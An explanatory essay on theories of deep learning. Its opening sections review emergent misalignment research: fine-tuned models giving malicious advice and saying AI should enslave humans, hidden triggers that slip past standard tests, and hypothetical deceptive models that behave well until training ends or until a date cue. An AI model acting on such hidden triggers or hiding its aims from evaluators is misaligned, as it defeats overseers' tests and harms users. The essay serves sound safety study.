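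## Narrow training with broad effects: what AI alignment needs from a theory

Two models can fit the same training data and behave differently on other inputs, and in language models the difference can be dangerous. In 2025 researchers trained language models to write insecure code, and the models also began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. People who work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, would like a theory that predicts such effects.

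### Training on insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and several later ones. In the original, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that had a security flaw. Neither the request nor the answer mentioned the flaw. One function for copying a file, for example, also gave everyone permission to change the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code in more than 80 percent of new coding tasks, as expected.

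Its answers to questions unrelated to code also changed. Some recommended crimes, and others proposed that AI should enslave humans. Another model scored the answers to eight selected questions and rated 20 percent of them misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. Its size depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the 20 percent rate fell to 6 percent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

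Three control conditions did not produce similar behavior:

- The answers contained secure code.
- The answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class on computer security.
- The training data taught the model to comply with harmful requests.

The condition with the class is the most informative because the code is identical and only the apparent intent differs. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model generalizes from the intent behind the answers.

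*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. But erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a base model, which had no safety training to lose, by placing their questions in a coding context.

### Did experts expect it?

Before publishing, the researchers gave colleagues a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who supervised the work, said the colleagues found the real results highly surprising (quoted in Boing Boing, 2025). According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, some people still called the outcome obvious after seeing it.

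Evans describes the survey as small, so it is modest evidence. A prediction written before the experiment would be stronger evidence, but Evans says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knows of no theory or argument that had predicted the effect. The explanations below were all proposed afterwards, so they have to be judged by whether they correctly predict other results.

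### Personas inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly control misalignment. The most effective one activates on toxic speech from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

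They suggest that a model learns many personas from its pretraining text. Training on bad answers strengthens the malicious personas, because these make bad answers more likely. Since a persona affects answers on every subject, this explanation fits the original result. The toxic feature may also give early warning of misalignment, because it became more active when only 5 percent of the training data were bad, while standard tests still found no misalignment.

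Later work suggests that such tests can miss misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. These models gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions. When told to answer as a Python string, models trained on 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time. Even 5 percent insecure code left some misalignment of this kind. The two studies used different harmless data, so this result doesn't directly confirm the early warning, but it is what one would expect if the warning was correct.

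Another natural prediction failed, namely that if the features come from pretraining, fine-tuning on the texts that activate them most should cause misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for such texts and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these texts did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Evidently the form of the data matters as well as the characters in it.

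Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that the model adopts a general evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the average fine-tuning prompt in the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would be a perfect ordering. When they instead instructed the original models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08.

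This comes close to an advance prediction, because the distances were available before fine-tuning. But Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer that gave the best correlation, which they could pick only after seeing the results. The distances also can't show whether a data set will cause misalignment, because they depend on the training prompts, which are the same in the secure and insecure data sets.

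Nadaf tested a version of the persona explanation in which bad answers are evidence about what kind of author the model should imitate. Bad answers on several subjects should then be stronger evidence than the same number on one subject. In the one model Nadaf studied, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects did increase misalignment. The results for insecure code were less favorable to the explanation. The first training step on insecure code moved the model towards misaligned answers more than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose, but after 375 steps the models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers at least as often.

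### A general solution that is easier to learn

A model could also learn to write insecure code and otherwise stay the same, and Evans says that networks can learn such narrow habits. But an assistant that is malicious only when writing Python would have few examples in the pretraining text. A generally malicious character is more common there, so training may produce it more easily.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite measurements by Soligo and co-authors in which the general solution was more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. They then trained a model on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules to see whether any led to a narrower solution. None produced clearly better behavior at an equal or lower training loss.

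That result agrees with the explanation, but it is a weak test because all the schedules may have led to the same solution. So far, the explanation mostly accounts for results researchers already knew. To predict a new case, they would need to measure how easy each solution is before they train the model. Otherwise, they could call whichever solution appears the easier one.

### Changing how the data are framed

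In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and removed it for testing. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three data sets. They propose that bad answers are less surprising after such an instruction, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. The educational purpose in the original control would work the same way.

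This explanation did predict a new result. Tan and colleagues taught a small model to write in capitals when its instructions called it Alice and in Spanish when they called it Bob. The explanation implies that adding "You are Alice" to later training examples should keep the model from picking up capitals as a general habit, but only if it has already learned that Alice writes in capitals. Instructions of this kind worked only after the model had learned the association.

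The explanation did not predict how the remaining misalignment would behave. Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions similar in form to the one used in training could bring the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational control also gave misaligned answers when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts, so the control had prevented less misalignment than it seemed to.

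Ordinary topics can trigger misaligned behavior. In one data set, 20 percent of the recipes were for fish and contained poison, and the rest were harmless. A GPT-4o model trained on it gave misaligned answers to 8.7 percent of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip, and to none of those from a user bored on a road trip.

Details of the data can also mislead researchers about how easily misalignment goes away. Wang and colleagues removed it from one model with 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly fast recovery in other experiments, but traces it largely to a difference in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned again.

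### What an average leaves out

To have foreseen all this, a theory would need to predict how training on code changes answers about other subjects. It would also need to predict which solution training selects, since a thoroughly malicious assistant can write the same insecure code as an assistant with a single bad habit. Finally, it would have to cover failures too rare to turn up in tests.

Forecasts of a model's loss, however accurate, provide none of this. Suppose two models differ on only one prompt in a million, where the loss of one is higher by 10. Even if that difference leads to a disaster, their average losses differ by only 0.00001, which is far too little for any scaling law to detect.

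Ordinary testing has a similar limit. If 10,000 random prompts produce no failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that answers a billion prompts a day would fail on 300,000 of them.

A failure that is rare in tests may also become common in use. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Error bounds don't cover such a change between testing and use.

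### Estimating failures without waiting for them

Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to estimate a network's failure rate by analyzing its weights instead of running it on many inputs. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate, and also a heuristic one because it comes without a proof.

For example, suppose a network adds up the outputs of 100 independent neurons, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability on a random input, and does something harmful if the sum is 60 or more. Testing random inputs would reveal this behavior about once in 1.8 billion attempts. But its probability can be estimated without any testing. The sum has a mean of 0 and a variance of 100, so its standard deviation is 10 and the threshold is six standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, the probability of a value at least that high is about 1 in a billion. The exact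 probability is 0.56 in a billion, so a few lines of arithmetic give an answer within a factor of two.

Training can ruin this estimate. If all 100 neurons have learned to respond to the same feature, the sum is always 100 or −100 and the network fails half the time. The estimator therefore needs information about the structure that training has created. According to PulseAugur's *ARC details AI alignment research pipeline using mechanistic estimators*, ARC plans to monitor training, detect such structure as it forms and pass it to the estimator as "advice".

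People need not be able to understand the advice. *ARC progress update* says that an explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it. Circuit tracing, by contrast, looks for explanations that people can read. ARC's immediate goal is to match random sampling by producing estimates at least as accurate as those from random inputs, using the same amount of computation.

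The latest results are encouraging for untrained networks. PulseAugur's *New mechanistic estimation method outperforms sampling for wide random MLPs* describes a 2026 method for wide networks with random weights that tracks cumulants, quantities such as the mean and variance that describe the shape of a distribution. The method is more accurate than sampling, needs less computation, and looks particularly promising for rare events.

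Trained networks are much harder. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* says that matching sampling would be "a major research breakthrough" for a network with only 432 weights, and large language models have billions. Hilton's team has tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs on transformers with one to four layers, which are still tiny by comparison.

### Choosing data to shape a model

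The research group Timaeus approaches the problem through training data. Hoogland (2025) argues in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that data shape a model's internal structure, which determines its behavior. Most alignment methods already consist of ordinary training on carefully chosen data, so Hoogland thinks alignment needs a theory of how data affect models.

Timaeus uses singular learning theory to study small changes first. Let φ be a property of the model, such as the rate of harmful answers, and let h be a small change in the mixture of training data. Then

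new φ ≈ old φ + h × χ

where χ, the susceptibility, says how strongly the property responds. If the rate is 2 percent and χ is 0.5, raising the share of some kind of text by 1 percentage point should raise the rate to about 2.5 percent.

Susceptibilities can also link data to particular parts of a network. In a language model, they separated the attention heads that continue repeated patterns from the other heads. In an image classifier, measurements of how training on one picture affects the loss on another recovered much of the hierarchy of animals in ImageNet. The long-term aim, which Timaeus calls patterning, is to work backwards from a desired structure to the data that would produce it.

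Emergent misalignment would be a hard test for this method. Dubiński and colleagues found that, for some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share increased. The formula above is linear, so it can't reproduce a peak. Hoogland suggests adding higher-order terms for larger changes, but it is unknown how many a language model would need. Hoogland also acknowledges that the theory's Bayesian learner differs from actual training.

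### How much theory does safety need?

Hoogland's case for a deep theory rests on the history of steam engines. In 1817 a boiler explosion on a steamboat in Norwich killed ten people. Engineers had improved engines by trial and error and were using higher pressures than they understood. Thermodynamics later explained how engines work, and Hoogland expects that increasingly powerful AI will need a comparable theory. Betley and colleagues also call for a science of alignment that can predict when training will cause misalignment.

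The same history supports people who would settle for less than a theory. After the explosion, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, none of which required thermodynamics. The AI counterparts would be safeguards, tests in many different situations and monitoring of features such as the toxic persona. Evans thinks methods for looking inside models are still too weak to replace behavioral tests, although hidden triggers can defeat those tests.

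A more pessimistic view is that a theory will come too late to matter. By Hoogland's account, thermodynamics took another two to five decades to arrive, whereas developers release new AI models every few months. ARC's returning executive director is more hopeful, calling ARC's agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC* and planning to spend six months advancing it.

Emergent misalignment gives some support to partial theories. Anthropic already uses inoculation prompting when it trains its models, although nobody fully understands why the method works. But measurement alone would not have been enough, because models passed the standard tests but failed when someone mentioned fishing. The researchers found that trigger because they had chosen the training data. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong with the data would need luck or a theory of where to look.

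### Would training produce a deceptive model?

The most serious version of this problem is a model that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other aims later. Such a model could have the same training loss as an honest one, so whether training would produce it depends on inductive bias.

One argument that training would produce a deceptive model is based on counting. A model with almost any long-term aim has a reason to behave well until training is over, but developers want only a few of those aims. If training selects more or less at random among the solutions that fit, it will probably select a deceptive one. The opposing argument is based on simplicity. A deceptive model has to do everything an honest one does and also work out when to pretend, so a preference for simple solutions should favor honesty.

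Present theory cannot settle either argument. The counting argument requires knowing the relative volumes of weight space that the two kinds of solution occupy, and gradient descent does not always find solutions in proportion to their volume. The simplicity argument assumes that honesty is simpler by whatever measure training favors. Researchers have compared such biases for digit classifiers and other small networks, but nobody can yet calculate them for the aims of a large language model.

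Explanations of emergent misalignment have predicted the results of a few experiments in advance and partly explain the mechanism, but they provide no guarantee. ARC's estimates work as an effective theory of wide random networks, and Timaeus has the beginnings of an effective theory of how small changes in data affect a model. Neither can yet predict rare failures in a large trained model.

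## Lists of phenomena that a theory must explain

Emergent misalignment is one of many results that surprised neural network researchers. They often list such results, along with other open questions, so they can check proposed theories against the list.

*Puzzles of modern machine learning* (Windows on Theory, 2019), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, describes six puzzles. His stated reason was that people often say nobody understands deep learning but seldom say exactly what is not understood. Sedghi, Bengio and colleagues, who organized a conference workshop that year, had a more experimental aim. In *Identifying and Understanding Deep Learning Phenomena*, they asked for work that isolates a phenomenon, measures it, and then replicates or refutes it.

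Simon and colleagues look for behavior that very different networks share. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. The group looks for such behavior because its cause must lie in what the networks have in common and may therefore be simple. They also list ten open directions. The table compares some of these with Barak's puzzles and with questions that the statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995.

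| Subject | Breiman, 1995 | Windows on Theory, 2019 | Simon and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Why don't networks with many weights overfit? | Which properties of training lead to good generalization? | Does training favor simple functions, and by what measure? |
| Optimization | Why does training avoid poor minima? | Why can gradient descent minimize the loss at all? | Why do some optimizers work better than others? |
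| Data | | What makes images and text easy to learn? | What would a theory of natural data look like? |
| Inner workings | | Can we explain a network's decisions from its neurons? | What is a feature, and do different networks learn the same ones? |
| Robustness | | Why do tiny changes to a picture fool a network? | |
| Scale | | | What determines the exponents of scaling laws? |

All three lists include generalization and optimization, and the two later lists also include data and inner workings. These topics are too broad to test a theory directly. Narrower phenomena such as double descent are easier to test a theory against, because one can calculate whether the theory implies them.

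### Double descent

Statistics textbooks teach that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gets more flexible. A model with too few weights misses real patterns, and one with too many fits noise in the training data. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) found that the U can be the first part of a longer curve.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 10,000 handwritten digits, keeping its first layer fixed at random values and fitting only the output weights. As they added neurons, the test error fell and then rose to a peak at 10,000 neurons, where the training error reached zero and the classifier was useless. With still more neurons, the test error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. An ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, gave a similar curve. It first fit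 its training data exactly when it had about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden neurons. In both cases the peak came where the number of trained weights equaled the number of examples times the ten outputs.

The café network shows why. Suppose the true prices are again 2 dollars for a coffee and 4 for a cake, and there are two receipts. The first is for one coffee and one cake, but the cashier charged 6.50 dollars by mistake instead of 6. The second is for ten coffees and eleven cakes and is correct at 64 dollars. The only prices that fit both receipts are 7.50 dollars for a coffee and −1 dollar for a cake. Because the two orders have almost the same proportions, a mistake of 50 cents changes the fitted price of a cake by 5 dollars. For three coffees and a cake, the network predicts a bill of 21.50 dollars instead of 10.

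If we add a third weight for packets of sugar, which are free, and the first customer took three packets and the second none, infinitely many sets of prices fit the receipts. Gradient descent from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is 2.90 dollars for a coffee, 3.18 for a cake and 0.14 for a packet of sugar. The predicted bill for three coffees and a cake drops to 11.88 dollars. The extra weight helps because the sugar accounts for 42 cents of the first bill, which is most of the cashier's mistake.

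The same thing happens on average in larger problems. Take n examples with independent, normally distributed inputs, and add noise with a variance of 1 to the labels. For p weights, the noise raises the average squared test error by

p / (n − p − 1) if p < n − 1
n / (p − n − 1) if p > n + 1

With 100 examples, this gives:

| Weights | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
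| Error due to noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

The average test error is infinite with 99 to 101 weights. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) traces the peak to the smallest singular value of the table of inputs, which is close to zero when some combination of the inputs barely varies across the examples, as with the two café orders.

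Noise is only part of the error. If the true function depends equally on all the inputs, the solution with the smallest weights also misses a share of it equal to 1 − n/p, which is 90 percent with 100 training examples and 1,000 weights. The second descent therefore does not always end below the first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that double descent does not mean larger models always generalize better.

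Regularization can remove the peak. If we add the sum of the squared weights to the café network's total squared error, the version without sugar learns prices of 2.91 dollars for a coffee and 3.15 for a cake. It no longer matches the receipts exactly, but its prices are almost as good as those of the network with the extra weight. According to *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023), the peak in standard linear models shrinks as this penalty grows and disappears when the penalty has its best value.

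### A mystery or an old result?

Statisticians had seen double descent long before it came to look like a central mystery. It looked like one because it seemed to contradict basic statistics. Belkin and colleagues quote a textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the curve to experiments with linear classifiers in 1989, which also showed that regularization helps. Later researchers found that adding random inputs could improve a classifier at the peak. Some methods, such as linear support vector machines, showed no peak.

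The curve doesn't contradict the mathematics of the trade-off either. That mathematics divides a model's expected error into bias, the error that remains after averaging over many training sets, and variance, the amount by which the model changes from one training set to another. It doesn't require variance to keep rising as weights are added.

Loog and colleagues acknowledge that Belkin and colleagues went well beyond the older work by showing double descent in neural networks and random forests. The peak is now largely explained, at least for linear models. It is harder to explain why test error falls so low in the second descent on real data. Belkin and colleagues suggest that larger networks can represent smoother functions that fit the data. This again makes generalization depend on inductive bias, which Breiman had already asked about.

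### Neural collapse and lottery tickets

Neural collapse is a pattern in the last hidden layer of a classifier. In 2020 Papyan and co-authors found that, late in training, this layer outputs nearly the same list of numbers for every training image in a class. The average lists for different classes also end up equally far apart, so the averages for three classes form an equilateral triangle and those for four form a regular tetrahedron.

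According to Simon and colleagues, theorists have explained this arrangement as the one that minimizes the cross-entropy loss with a little weight decay. Weight decay keeps the lists short, and equal spacing separates the classes as well as possible for that length. This argument doesn't refer to the content of the images, so a network that has memorized random labels could collapse too, which makes collapse weak evidence about generalization.

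Full collapse requires the network to first fit its data closely, so we should not expect it if training stops early. Language models also have too few dimensions to form the complete pattern. Placing C points at equal distances takes C − 1 dimensions, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 49,999, but the last layer of a language model typically has only several thousand.

A lottery ticket is a small part of a network that learns as well on its own as the whole network does. Frankle and Carbin introduced the idea in 2019. They trained a network, removed many of its weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained again. The smaller network matched the original's accuracy in the same number of steps or fewer. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that every large network with random weights contains a lottery ticket.

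The usual explanation is that a large network contains so many smaller ones (about 10³⁰¹ if it has just 1,000 weights) that some are likely to start with suitable values. In 2020 Malach and co-authors proved that a large enough random network contains a part that approximates any given smaller network without training. This makes the existence of tickets plausible but doesn't show that ordinary training relies on them.

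Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that the procedure for finding lottery tickets is very sensitive to hyperparameters. Liu and co-authors found in 2019 that a ticket's initial weights gave it no advantage over new random ones when the learning rate was well chosen. No one has found a practical way to identify tickets before training, which would be needed to save computation. Frankle himself has since said that he doesn't think people should work on lottery tickets as a research area.

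### How much is an explanation worth?

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that double descent, grokking and lottery tickets are edge cases that challenge our intuitions but rarely matter in practice. Double descent generally doesn't appear when developers scale up language models, probably because regularization and early stopping suppress it. Attempts to produce grokking in realistic settings have mostly failed or required unusually large initial weights. Yet 149 papers at one conference in 2024 mentioned at least one of the three.

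They conclude that explaining an edge case for its own sake is like solving a puzzle. To illustrate the danger, they offer a mock theory in which prime numbers cause both double descent and grokking. When they rounded a network's weights to whole numbers and counted the primes, the count closely followed test performance in both cases. The real reason for this match is that 0 and 1 are not prime, so the count rises as weights grow.

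They call such accounts narrow ad hoc hypotheses and prefer broad explanatory theories, which also apply outside the setting they were first developed for. They think double descent was valuable because it led researchers to reconsider memorization and the bias-variance trade-off in general.

They judge breadth by usefulness, but some researchers want to understand networks whether or not it is useful. The prime-number theory also fails as science, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network changes the number of primes without changing any of the network's outputs. The same rescaling makes sharpness unreliable.

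It is a weaker objection that a phenomenon is rare in practice, because an artificial experiment can isolate a mechanism that other mechanisms normally hide. Training a classifier on random labels has no practical use, but it showed that a limit on which functions a network can fit doesn't explain why it generalizes. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) defend simplified models on similar grounds in *Position*, since physicists often reduce a complex system to a solvable one that keeps its essential principles. Jeffares and van der Schaar largely agree, and recommend edge cases as stress tests for general theories. In each case, researchers still have to show that the isolated mechanism also operates under normal conditions, which they could check by making the experiment more realistic one step at a time.

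### What goes wrong with a checklist

Which phenomena people list as surprising depends on what they expected. Double descent would not have been on anyone's list if textbooks had drawn the whole test-error curve. The choice also depends on what is easy to measure. Simon and colleagues caution that most large-scale statistics of a network follow no simple law, so the known laws are not a representative sample of what networks do.

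Counting how many entries a theory explains can also mislead, because the entries are not independent. Nam and colleagues use one family of models, linear in each layer, to explain neural collapse, grokking, the difference between lazy and feature-learning networks, and the sudden emergence of abilities. If they are right, a theory that accounts for all four may have passed only one test. Conversely, a single entry can cover several phenomena. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) describes two error peaks in the same type of model. One comes entirely from noise in the labels, while the other also comes from the random initial weights.

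These lists also become outdated. The 2019 puzzles concern classifiers, and Barak remarked even then that one calendar year was equivalent to about ten years in machine learning. In a more recent list in *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, Telgarsky asks what language models can compute with and without writing out their reasoning. Telgarsky also labels two older, still unsolved problems "forgotten", one of which is to prove when networks need less data than kernels.

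The most serious weakness of such lists is that a flexible theory can be fitted to every entry afterwards. *Quick Paper Review* criticizes learning mechanics for mainly producing retrodictions of known phenomena. Even a correct derivation may leave the cause in doubt. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (2020) attributes the double-descent peak entirely to variance, whereas other researchers had attributed it to both variance and bias. Both analyses yield the peak, so they would score equally on a checklist.

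### Entries that could rule a theory out

Most of these problems come from entries that are little more than a name. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend recording which data, architectures and optimizers produce a phenomenon and what makes it stronger or weaker, and sharing code that reproduces it. The workshop organizers also wanted statements precise enough to measure.

An entry on double descent could state that test error peaks when labels are noisy, regularization is weak, and the number of weights is close to the number of examples times the number of outputs. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) adds that this count holds for squared error and that redundant inputs or weights shift the peak. The entry should give the size of the effect, such as the tenfold rise in error due to noise as the linear example goes from 50 to 90 weights. It should also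 list cases without a peak, including well-regularized regression and linear support vector machines, because a theory that predicted a peak there would be wrong even if it reproduced the original curves.

The first requirement in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), drawn from the random-label experiment, is that one theory must explain both generalization and memorization. Valle-Pérez and Louis list seven requirements in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020). One is that a theory should reproduce the fact that adding weights to an already large network changes its error very little. Their own bound does not meet all seven, so the list can count against even a theory they favor.

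## Criteria for choosing between theories, and the proposal for a learning mechanics

When two theories account for the same phenomena, researchers need other criteria to choose between them. Philosophers of science have studied how researchers in older fields make this choice. Thomas Kuhn named five virtues of a good theory, and Imre Lakatos gave most weight to predicting new facts. Simon and colleagues have their own list of virtues for learning mechanics, the physics-like theory of training they hope to build.

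### Five virtues that can disagree

Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, describes the five virtues as follows:

- Accuracy: the theory's consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories about related matters.
- Scope: its consequences reach far beyond the facts that its inventors set out to explain.
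- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads researchers to new phenomena, or to unnoticed links between known ones.

Kuhn regards these as standard criteria but denies that they settle every choice. Scientists can reasonably disagree about how a criterion applies to a particular case, and different criteria can favor different theories. In Copernicus's time, consistency favored Ptolemy, because accepted physics explained falling stones and drifting clouds by assuming that the Earth stands still at the center. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, and whether it was simpler depended on what one counted. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain in outline why planets sometimes seem to move backwards,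 while Ptolemy needed two.

Even accuracy can favor different theories for different phenomena. Chemists who believed in oxygen could explain the weights of substances in reactions, while their opponents, who believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Theorists of deep learning face similar choices. Scaling laws forecast the loss of large language models better than anything derived from the equations of training, but the central flow predicts the path of the weights in small networks, which no scaling law describes.

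Counting how many criteria favor each theory doesn't always identify a best one. Suppose the order of three theories is A, B, C by accuracy, B, C, A by scope and C, A, B by simplicity. Two of the three criteria then favor A over B, two favor B over C, and two favor C over A. The philosopher Samir Okasha used Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, to argue that the problem is general, because no rule that meets certain reasonable conditions can turn such rankings into a single overall ranking. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* tries to avoid this result by using Kuhn's claim that the choice is partly subjective. It also helps to consider the size of the differences, which rankings leave out, since most people would give up a little simplicity for a theory that is ten times as accurate.

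### Predicting something new

*Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) proposed a firmer test. A theory is better than its rival if it rules out more possible observations and some of these extra predictions turn out to be true.

Lakatos applied the test to series of theories, which he called research programmes. The theories in a programme share a hard core of central claims, and researchers protect this core by revising other assumptions when a prediction fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a programme is progressive if its successive theories predict new facts and some of these predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. One of Lakatos's main examples of progress was the return of Halley's comet when and where Halley had calculated from Newton's theory.

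Mercury's orbit was a problem for Lakatos's original definition of a novel fact. The orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory did not explain and Einstein's general theory of relativity did. But astronomers had known about the shift for decades, so under that definition relativity got no credit for explaining it. Lakatos later accepted an amendment by Elie Zahar, under which a known fact also counts as novel if no rival theory predicts it and the programme's hard core was not devised to explain it.

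The amendment helps in judging retrodictions in deep learning because it focuses on what theorists used to build a theory. For example, the size of the oscillations supports the central flow, but the plateau doesn't, because the derivation assumes it. Double descent was already known when theorists found that their formulas for kernel regression reproduce it, but they hadn't built it into the formulas, so the agreement is some evidence for them.

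### What learning mechanics would be

Mechanics is the branch of physics that studies how forces move objects. Simon and colleagues see training in similar terms, with gradients acting as the forces that move a network through the space of its possible weights. They want a "learning mechanics" that describes this movement through large-scale statistics and predicts typical results, rather than one that proves worst-case bounds. As evidence that such a theory is emerging, they point to networks simple enough to solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, empirical laws such as scaling laws, hyperparameter rules such as μP, and behavior that very different networks share.

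They list seven properties that the theory should have. The last column of the table shows the closest of Kuhn's criteria.

| Property | Meaning | Kuhn's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | It starts from the equations of training, and theorists eventually derive any temporary assumptions | Consistency, in part |
| Mathematical | It makes unambiguous statements about quantities | Accuracy |
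| Predictive | Simple, repeatable measurements support its claims | Accuracy |
| Comprehensive | One picture covers training, inner representations and final weights, without every detail | Scope, in part |
| Intuitive | It is simple and makes deep learning less mysterious | Simplicity |
| Useful | It reduces the tuning of hyperparameters, guides the design of data sets and supports safety work | None |
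| Humble | It is explicit about where it stops working | None |

Fruitfulness is missing from the last column. Usefulness comes closest, but Simon and colleagues mean usefulness to engineers, whereas Kuhn meant new research findings. Comprehensiveness also differs from Kuhn's scope, since theorists could cover training, representations and weights by fitting their theory to known facts about each. If the list is read literally, a theory could have all seven properties without predicting anything new, and Lakatos would call a programme of such theories degenerating. Simon and colleagues do want new predictions, such as the exponents of scaling laws before anyone measures them, but novelty should be a separate criterion.

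Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and they accept this in exchange for a simple picture of realistic networks. This humility is reasonable if they state the limits beforehand. Otherwise, theorists could misuse it by counting a success on modular addition as evidence and dismissing a failure there as a special case.

Learning mechanics aims at two of the four standards, effective theory and advance prediction. It deliberately leaves out worst-case guarantees, which matter when a single rare failure could do great harm. It also leaves out meaning, which Simon and colleagues think their theory will be too low-level to deal with on its own. They illustrate the difficulty by inviting readers to write down a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels.

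The proposal for a learning mechanics leaves meaning largely to two other fields. It compares learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. For the models that turned malicious after training on insecure code, a psychologist of AI would establish when they give harmful advice. A biologist would look for the features responsible, such as the one for toxic characters, and a physicist would work out why training strengthened those features instead of only teaching the models to write insecure code. The fields can also help one another. Interpretability researchers often assume that features correspond to directions in a network's activity and that only a few matter for any one input. Learning mechanics might show when these assumptions hold.

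### Chan's criticism and second thoughts

In *Quick Paper Review*, Lawrence Chan, a co-author of Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition, thinks that Simon and colleagues make a better case that some theory exists than that it is broad or useful. In his view, researchers have mainly used learning mechanics to produce more of it, and it explains results that were already known. The notable exception is μP, but researchers can find its rules by experiment or derive them from a toy model. Chan also reports, from conversations with engineers, that academic theories of this kind have not helped with large language models. Finally, learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so it could not serve as a rigorous tool for auditing that network.

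The last point is correct, but it is more a criticism of the paper's title, which promises a theory of deep learning, than of the theory itself, since Simon and colleagues assign that task to interpretability. The engineers' verdict on usefulness does not seem to fit μP. When Imbue, the company where Simon works, announced the paper in April 2026, it wrote that developers use μP to train production-scale language models, and several published recipes confirm this. The charge of retrodiction is more serious, and it is true of much of the work, though not all. Kunin and colleagues, for example, calculated the order in which a small network would learn waves of different strengths.

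One commenter defended the field by comparing it to the study of neurons. On average, each firing neuron must make exactly one other neuron fire, because otherwise activity in the brain would die out or end in a seizure. This rule helps separate what depends on single neurons from what depends on their organization, though it doesn't explain what a brain computes. Chan replied that deriving the rule takes hardly any mathematics, and that toy models of superposition had arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading AI company uses techniques derived from them.

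In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, posted a few days later, Chan partly retracted the criticism after reconsidering a success that was already known, μP. It had seemed to be the work of one genius, Greg Yang, but now looked like the product of a tradition whose predictions had come true. This is close to what Lakatos meant by a progressive programme.

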